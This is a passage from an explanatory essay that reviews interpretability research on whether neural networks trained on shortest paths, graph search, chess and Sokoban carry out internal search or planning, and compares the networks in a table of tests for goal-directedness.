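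In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on about a million examples from graphs with 3 to 10 nodes. Each example listed the edges, the start and the target, followed by a shortest path that a standard program had computed. Two-layer networks reached 99.42% accuracy on graphs not in the training data, but one-layer networks could not learn the task.

The model's first layer gave each edge a position in an abstract space. Distances in this space had a correlation of 0.92 with those in a spectral embedding, a standard construction that tends to put well-connected parts of a graph close together. Attention heads in the second layer then picked out the edges at the current node and the edges at the target. The researchers found no evidence of the usual method, which builds up shortest distances one node at a time.

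This suggested a simple algorithm that repeatedly takes whichever edge at the current node is closest to any edge at the target. Consider a ring of six nodes, numbered 0 to 5. The embedding places its six edges evenly around a circle, say of radius 1. To get from node 0 to node 2, the algorithm can start with edge 0–1, which is 1 unit from the nearest edge at the target, or edge 0–5, which is 1.73 units away. It moves to node 1 and then to node 2, without ever constructing the longer route around the ring.

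A hand-written version of this algorithm scored 99.32%. The similar score is weak evidence that the network works the same way, since any two methods that are right 99% of the time agree on nearly every case. A successful prediction about network size is more informative. A graph with 10 nodes can have 45 edges, so Cohen and colleagues expected the network to need hidden states of more than 45 numbers. Networks with 64 numbers learned the task, and those with 32 learned it only when the graphs had at most 25 edges. But the researchers did not intervene on the edge positions, so it is not certain that the network's choices depend on them.

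### A network that tracks many routes

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) found a more thorough kind of search in networks trained on paths that did not have to be the shortest. The networks had to name the next node on any path from a start to a goal, in graphs with one-way edges and up to 41 nodes. The main networks had six layers and were trained on 883 million examples.

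The training graphs made a large difference. In ordinary random graphs, a network usually has to look only one or two steps ahead to find the right branch, and a network trained on them did badly when it had to look further. The researchers then built a balanced set in which every amount of look-ahead was equally common and shortcuts did not help. A network trained on this set was nearly perfect on all types of graph.

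To find the algorithm, the researchers set individual attention weights to zero or to a large value. They counted a weight in the last layer as important if changing it lowered the score of the network's answer by more than 0.4. They then changed node labels and positions in the input to find what information each important weight depended on.

The results fitted an algorithm that works on every node at once. For each node, the network stores a set of other nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. In a chain of one-way edges from node 1 to node 9, node 1's set initially extends to node 2. The first merge can extend it to node 3, the second to node 5 and the third to node 9. The network can then choose the branch whose set contains the goal. This algorithm accounted for almost all the examples tested in the trained networks, but not in an untrained one.

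Training often failed to produce search, even though search was useful and the training data were nearly ideal. Fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew, and larger networks did not reliably need less training.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches sequences of moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. The network receives a position and assigns a probability to each legal move. It has 109 million parameters and learned to match the results of tree searches that an earlier version had carried out.

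The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one did not. In one, white moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and white's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move. To test this, they replaced the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position.

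Replacing the activations for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the squares not directly involved averaged 0.55. One attention head carried information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

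These interventions are good evidence that the network uses information about a future move, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined 609 positions with two good continuations. Disrupting the square of the third move in one continuation often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as we would expect if the network compares the two lines. Cruz also found weak effects from moves as far ahead as the seventh, but acknowledges that the experiments cannot separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

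Look-ahead also does not always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They identified 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. Information about future moves was still present and affected the output, but the last layers shifted the output towards safer moves. Pushing the activations against this shift restored the correct move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

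The training targets did not cause these errors. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates such targets, it devoted an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. In 97% of cases, the network's estimate of the outcome was also more favourable after the correct move than after the one it chose. So a network can contain both a look-ahead mechanism and a measure of success, yet choose a move that scores lower on that measure.

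### Planning without a searcher to copy

Leela might have learned to look ahead by imitating the searches that supplied its training targets. Networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, are a useful comparison because they have no examples from a search program to copy. They learn from rewards for their own play, so they are not predictors in the same sense.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning: the network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes to read where the network would push each box. The decoded routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the network replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. Altering these representations could make the network carry out a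 different plan.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) identified much of the mechanism in a similar network. Certain activations represent pushing a box in a particular direction from a particular square. The network's weights extend a route one square at a time, obstacles send a negative signal back along it, and stronger routes suppress weaker ones that conflict with them. Erasing what 59 route-related channels had stored from the previous step reduced the puzzle-solving rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Changing the activations for box movements produced the intended alternative action 86.3% of the time.

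This is close to the repeated revision that premise 3 requires. The network also solved 4.7% more puzzles when it could process the opening position several times before moving, which is what we would expect if the extra processing improves its plan.

### Which networks pass the three tests

The table applies the tests for a represented objective, a comparison of options, and an output that changes to suit a new objective.

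| Network | Represented objective | Comparison of options | Response to a new objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamical systems (von Oswald) | Partly: a rule's error on past states | Partly: refines one estimate | Not tested |
| Shortest paths (Cohen) | Probably: distance to the target | Next edges only | Yes, if the target in the input counts |
| Paths to a goal (Saparov) | Yes: whether a branch reaches the goal | Yes | Yes, if the goal in the input counts |
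| Chess (Jenner, Cruz, Sandmann) | Partly: who is likely to win | Some evidence | Not tested |
| Sokoban (Bush, Taufeeque) | Partly: routes to target squares | Yes | Plans altered, but not the objective |

The least-squares predictor only partly meets the criterion of having an objective, because it uses the slope of L without needing to compute L itself. The single-layer version revises its estimate only once, so it hardly counts as searching.

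Only the path-finding network of Saparov and colleagues has a good case for passing all three tests. Its answer must change when the input specifies a different goal, because otherwise it could not be nearly perfect on balanced graphs. But the goal comes from the input and can change with the next one, so this is goal-directed computation within a single answer. A stricter version of the test would change the goal inside the network after it had processed the input, but the study does not report doing this.

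The chess and Sokoban interventions changed plans or preferences without replacing the objective. One could try to make the chess network treat losing as winning, then check whether its look-ahead supports losing moves.

### Why search appears in some networks

Extremal training data do not seem to be the cause of internal planning. The shortest-path network was trained on shortest paths, yet it apparently chose each edge by a simple comparison of distances. The network that tracked many routes was trained on paths that had to reach the goal but did not have to be the shortest.

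A network can also learn to search without targets from a search program. The Sokoban networks had no such targets, and the shortest-path network had them but showed no signs of the same kind of search. Such targets can still help. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from suitable records of the search itself. Each step of depth-first search follows a fairly simple rule, moving to an unvisited neighbour or, if there is none, going back. The network outputs every node that the search visits, including those on failed branches, so the search is spread over a long series of outputs. The network learns to predict the next step much as it might predict the next state of a pendulum.

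The best-supported explanation for look-ahead is that the networks could not determine the next step from nearby information. The experiments with random and balanced graphs are the most direct evidence, because they kept the task the same and changed how far ahead the network had to look. Reliable search appeared when shortcuts stopped working. The chess study likewise found look-ahead in positions selected because a weaker network got them wrong. This condition is not enough to produce search, since the shortest-path network found a method that needed less computation and many networks failed on large graphs. The studies also differ in architecture, size and training, and none of them varied all three possible causes separately.

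Any section of a shortest path in a graph is itself a shortest path between its ends, just as any short section of the ball's flight has the least action. The ball's height and velocity allow only one continuation, but at a junction in a graph, several edges may each continue a shortest path, and the right one depends on the destination.
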